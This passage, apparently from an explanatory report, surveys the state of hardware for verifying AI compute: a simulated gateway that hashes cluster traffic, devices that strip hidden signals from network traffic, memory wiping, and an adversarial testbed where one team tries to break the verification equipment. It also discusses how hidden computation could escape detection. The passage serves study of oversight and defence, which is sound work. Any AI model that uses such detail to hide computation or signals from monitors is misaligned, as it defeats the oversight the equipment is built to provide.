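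Nobody has yet demonstrated the complete system. The strongest results are for exact repetition, which Cankaya tested with real models on real GPUs. The gateway that would clean and hash the traffic exists only as a simulation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports that this simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much.

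The difference in speed is less worrying because the simulation was written in Python, a slow language for this purpose. Researchers at Rice University had already built a device that removed hidden signals from network traffic at 100 gigabits a second, but they used a programmable switch and assumed that one party could trust it. Nobody has built a version with fixed circuits, which would be harder to attack through software. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour.

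Other parts are also at an early stage. Cankaya reports that Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run first experiments on wiping memory and is studying whether splitters work on the fastest cables. How to install and power the equipment securely is still unresolved. In a discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, one commenter argued that a first system could classify workloads roughly and raise a warning, without having to prove what every job was. Such a system would be easier to build but would bring back the false alarms of the detectors described earlier.

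The parts also need testing by people trying to defeat them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds verification equipment and another tries to break it. Its targets include estimating, to within 10 percent, how much computing an H100 does from its power use, and detecting unauthorised movement of GPUs and network traffic above an approved limit. These are the company's goals for its own project, not results, and an estimate with a 10 percent error would be far too imprecise to reveal the hidden 1 percent in Gloria Z's example.
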